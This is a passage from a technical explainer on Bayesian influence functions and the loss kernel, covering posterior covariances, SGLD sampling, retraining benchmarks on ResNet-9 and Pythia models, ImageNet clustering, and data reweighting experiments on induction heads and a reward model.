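As γ approaches zero, the BIF slowly approaches 3/8. This is also the BIF for the regular model y = wx on the same points, where the classical influence is 1/2 and the trace correction is −1/8. Weak localisation therefore recovers the regular model's BIF, but the distribution then spreads far along both axes and no longer describes the neighbourhood of one trained model.

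The covariance also can't make up for information missing from the training data. Suppose we train the linear model on two examples, both with input (1, 0) and with targets 1 and 3, and want to know how they influence the prediction for (0, 1). If we use the parameters w_1 and w_2, then w_1 and w_2 are independent under the local posterior, so the BIF is 0. If we instead write the second coefficient as w_1 + u and localise w_1 and u, the first example's BIF is −1/(2 + γ). So the Gaussian factor now determines the answer, as the pseudo-inverse did before.

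### The loss kernel

The matrix counterpart of the BIF has entries

C_ij = Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j).

Adam and colleagues call this the loss kernel and compute it for any pair of inputs, whether or not the model saw them in training. A large positive entry means that changes to the parameters tend to raise or lower both losses together.

The loss kernel C is always a Gram matrix, because for any numbers c_1, …, c_n, the sum of c_i c_j C_ij over all i and j is the variance of c_1ℓ_1 + … + c_nℓ_n, which can't be negative. Unlike the influence Gram matrix, C keeps this property even when the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, so we can always use it to define distances, clusters and outlier scores.

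Other properties of the influence Gram matrix K hold only approximately for C. The rank of K is at most the number of parameters p, but C can have a higher rank because the losses are not linear in w. For our three points, K has rank 1 and C has rank 2. Iba fitted a cubic curve, which has four coefficients, to 30 artificial data points and found four clearly non-zero eigenvalues when the noise level was known. Estimating the noise level as well added a fifth parameter and gave five or six non-zero eigenvalues, with no clear cutoff.

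The rows of C also need not sum to zero, because doubling every example's weight leaves ŵ unchanged but narrows the posterior, which changes the posterior average of the losses. We can make the rows sum to zero by subtracting the mean loss over the training set from each ℓ_i before computing the covariances, as Iba does in a centred version of the W-kernel.

The trace of C over the training set, written V, is the sum of the loss variances. It plays the same role as the trace of K. Watanabe's information criterion, WAIC, uses V to correct the training loss for overfitting. In singular learning theory, Watanabe's theory of models with non-invertible Fisher matrices, the average of V over datasets tends to

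2ν(β)/β.

Here β without a subscript is the inverse temperature, which multiplies the whole training loss in the posterior. The singular fluctuation ν determines how much larger a Bayesian model's error is on new data than on its training data. At β = 1, V estimates 2ν, which equals p in a regular, well-specified model.

In a singular model, 2ν can differ from p. The model y = abx has two parameters, but its losses depend only on the product ab. If the data come from a line with a non-zero slope, the posterior for ab behaves like the posterior for w in y = wx, so V tends to 1 instead of 2 because one parameter is redundant. These limits apply to the posterior for a growing dataset, so a trace computed at another temperature or with strong localisation may not match them.

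### Sampling the posterior

We can't compute these covariances exactly for a network, so researchers estimate them from samples. Kreer and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at ŵ.
2. Compute and record the loss on every training example we want to score and on every query.
3. Draw a random batch of m training examples and update the parameters by

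   w ← w − (ε/2)[(nβ/m) Σ_k ∇ℓ_k(w) + γ(w − ŵ)] + noise,

   where k runs over the batch, ε is the step size, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε in each coordinate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and run several such chains from ŵ.
5. Compute the sample covariance between each training example's recorded losses and each query's, and reverse the sign.

Step 2 requires only forward passes, one for each example and query at each draw. EK-FAC must first fit its curvature factors, which takes time proportional to the cube of each layer's width, but it can reuse them for later queries. The BIF has no fitting stage, but each new query requires another forward pass at every draw, so it is better suited to a few queries on a large model. It is also better suited to scoring individual tokens, because one set of forward passes gives the loss on every token, and hence the influence of every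 training token on every query token.

Sampling introduces its own errors. SGLD's step size ε distorts the distribution even with full batches, and small batches add further noise. For y = wx on our three points, with no localisation, the correct posterior variance is 1/14, but full-batch SGLD converges to a variance 3.6% too large at ε = 0.01 and 54% too large at ε = 0.1.

With small steps, the chain takes longer to spread out. In a flat direction, each update moves the parameters back towards ŵ by a fraction εγ/2 of their distance from it. In the timing experiment below, this fraction was 0.00075 and each chain ran for 500 steps. In that many steps, plain SGLD would reach only about half the posterior variance in flat directions.

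The number of draws also limits precision. With 400 independent draws, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, but consecutive SGLD draws are not independent. A covariance matrix computed from 400 draws has rank at most 399, however many training examples it covers.

### Tests against retraining

Kreer and colleagues (ICLR 2026) first tested the BIF on a ResNet-9 image classifier with about 2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They retrained it on 100 random subsets for each LDS estimate and repeated the whole procedure with five seeds. The BIF matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, doing slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. Both methods beat TRAK and the plain gradient inner product.

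EK-FAC was about five times as fast in this test, since fitting its factors takes little time on a small network. TRAK was at a disadvantage because Kreer and colleagues computed its scores from a single model instead of averaging over several.

The LDS values are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, they varied greatly between seeds, although the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity agreed with one another within each seed. Second, Kreer and colleagues' formula, as written, correlates predicted and actual losses across queries for each retrained model and then averages over the models, whereas the usual LDS correlates across models for each query. A method could do well on their version partly by identifying images that are hard for every model, so their values are not directly comparable with LDS values from other studies.

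The BIF did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of 4,096 sequences from Wikipedia. The BIF had an LDS of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.13. The BIF's score was the best from a wide search over sampling settings, so poor tuning within that range does not explain the gap. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampler. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of using a covariance, because they sampled only the attention parameters, while EK-FAC covers linear layers more generally.

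They then compared the running times of the BIF and EK-FAC on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 400 training sequences and 18 queries. For the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. Fitting took up much of EK-FAC's time, though with enough queries EK-FAC would make up for this initial delay. Its stored factors for the 2.8-billion-parameter model occupied 41 gibibytes. The experiment measured only speed and memory, because retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute.

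Scores for individual tokens on the largest model were easy to interpret. The losses on "She" and the French "elle" rose and fell together, as did those on "3" and "three". Scores for whole sequences were less informative. Neither the BIF nor EK-FAC found training sequences obviously related to a reply in which an assistant describes its objective function. These examples suggest that the covariance detects real relationships between tokens, but they do not show that removing one token from the training data would change the model's predictions for the other.

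### What the loss kernel finds in trained networks

Adam and colleagues tested the loss kernel on a case with a clear theoretical prediction. Suppose a network performs two tasks with separate sets of parameters, so that the loss on each task depends on only one set. The training loss is then a sum of two terms, one for each set, and the Gaussian factor is a product of two Gaussians, again one for each set. The two sets of parameters are therefore independent under the local posterior, so the loss on any example from one task has zero covariance with the loss on any example from the other.

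Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add and divide modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each operation, until it made no errors on the training set. Across 10,000 inputs, the covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while covariances between problems of the same operation were much larger. A map based on the kernel placed the two operations in separate clusters, with a small third cluster for divisions of zero. This agrees with the prediction, but they did not establish that the network uses separate parameters for the two tasks. The separate vocabularies may account for some of the separation.

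They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The computation took three hours on four GPUs. Images whose losses rose and fell together often had similar colours, textures or contents. They also belonged to nearby categories in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings behind ImageNet's labels, more often than chance would predict. During training, the kernel separated animals from objects first and formed clusters such as dogs later.

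In the same experiment, noise in the output layer caused spurious correlations, because it raises or lowers the loss on all images with the same label together, whatever the network has learned. Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly from ten SGLD steps on an untrained network, so they ignored links between images with the same label when drawing their maps. A high covariance can reflect the structure of the output layer, so it isn't enough to show that the network applies something it learned from one image to another.

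In another test, they gave 1,000 ImageNet training images wrong labels and trained until the network had memorised them. The mislabelled images had an average loss variance of 2.14, against 1.11 for the others. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one about 96% of the time. Finding mislabelled images by their loss variance is the counterpart of finding outliers by their self-influence.

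### Choosing the distribution

The inverse temperature β and the localisation strength γ are part of the definition of the local posterior, so changing them changes the question as well as the quality of the estimate. The Gaussian approximation shows how they combine. If H/n is the Hessian of the averaged loss, the covariance of the parameters is

(nβ · H/n + γI)⁻¹ = (1/(nβ)) · (H/n + (γ/(nβ))I)⁻¹.

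The factor 1/(nβ) rescales every score equally, and γ/(nβ) acts as damping on the averaged loss. The published experiments use strong damping by this measure:

| Experiment | nβ | γ | Equivalent damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIF, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| BIF, fine-tuned Pythia-14M | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |
| BIF, Pythia timing comparison | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Loss kernel, modular arithmetic | 500 | 30,000 | 60 |
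| Loss kernel, ImageNet | 20 | 4,000 | 200 |

For comparison, Kreer and colleagues set the EK-FAC damping to 10⁻⁸ in the CIFAR-10 test. In directions where the averaged loss has curvature far below 50, the leading term of the BIF in this test is close to a rescaled gradient inner product. The BIF still had a higher LDS than gradient similarity, so the steep directions or the higher-order terms must contribute, unless the sampler departed from the intended distribution.

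Kreer and colleagues say they have no rigorous way to choose β and γ. On CIFAR-10, the LDS changed little over a wide range of settings, as long as they discarded the first 100 draws and the sampled losses stabilised. On Pythia-14M, the LDS was sensitive to the settings. In the ImageNet experiments by Adam and colleagues, a low γ grouped images mainly by colour and a high γ grouped them by category. Kreer and colleagues suggest treating such differences as information about the network at different levels of detail. That may be useful for exploring what a network has learned, but a prediction about retraining needs one setting, which we would have to justify independently.

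Like damping, the Gaussian factor depends on the coordinates, so rescaling a ReLU unit changes the local posterior. In a regular model, this effect fades as the data grow, because H increases with n and γ does not. Along an exactly flat valley, H stays at zero however much data we have, so the Gaussian factor always determines how far the distribution spreads. Adam and colleagues hope to define a version of the kernel for infinite data that does not depend on the coordinates, but have not yet done so.

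### Whether training behaves like a posterior

Even perfect samples would predict the effect of retraining only if trained models were distributed roughly like the posterior. Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to predict retraining because they hypothesise that stochastic gradient training approximates Bayesian inference. The local posterior is also restricted, because its Gaussian factor stays centred on the old parameters when we change an example's weight, whereas a new training run can end far from them. In the distributional view of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the BIF predicts a shift in the mean of a distribution over models that may differ from the one training produces.

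Some recent work tests the hypothesis by using covariances to choose training data. A susceptibility is the derivative of a posterior average when the data distribution shifts slightly towards some chosen data. If the shift is towards a single example i, the susceptibility of φ is

−Cov(φ, ℓ_i − ℓ̄),

where ℓ̄ is the average loss. This is the BIF with the average loss subtracted, because giving one example a larger share of the data leaves less for the rest. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, collect the susceptibilities of several observables in a matrix and apply its pseudo-inverse to a desired change in those observables. The result is the smallest change in the data weights that should produce the desired change, to first order.

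They first applied this to induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a phrase by copying what followed its earlier occurrence. In a model with 3 million parameters, they identified the tokens most closely tied to these heads and changed those tokens' weight in training, using four models per setting. Setting the weight to zero almost entirely prevented the heads from forming, and doubling or quadrupling it made them form earlier.

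In a second experiment, transformers learned to classify sequences of brackets. The training data were consistent with two rules, one that checks whether the brackets are properly nested and one that only counts them. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find sequences that should favour one rule over the other, generated more of them, and trained 100 models on each modified dataset. On test sequences where the rules disagree, the original data gave an average accuracy of 0.310, where 1 means following the nesting rule. One modification lowered it to 0.004 and the other raised it to 0.497, both in the predicted direction. However, the second modification mainly made the nesting solution less tightly constrained, although it was designed to make the counting solution more tightly constrained. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction.

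Reward models score chatbot replies and often prefer long or heavily formatted ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They computed weights for the training pairs from susceptibilities and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on test pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style and fell by 14.0 points on pairs where the better answer had it. Overall accuracy barely changed. The weights were designed to produce this trade-off and were computed using losses on the same benchmark, so the gain does not measure performance on an independent test. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

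These experiments provide some evidence that posterior covariances can predict the direction in which gradient training responds to a change in the data. But they all reweight many examples at once, so they do not test whether the covariance for a single example predicts the effect of removing it.
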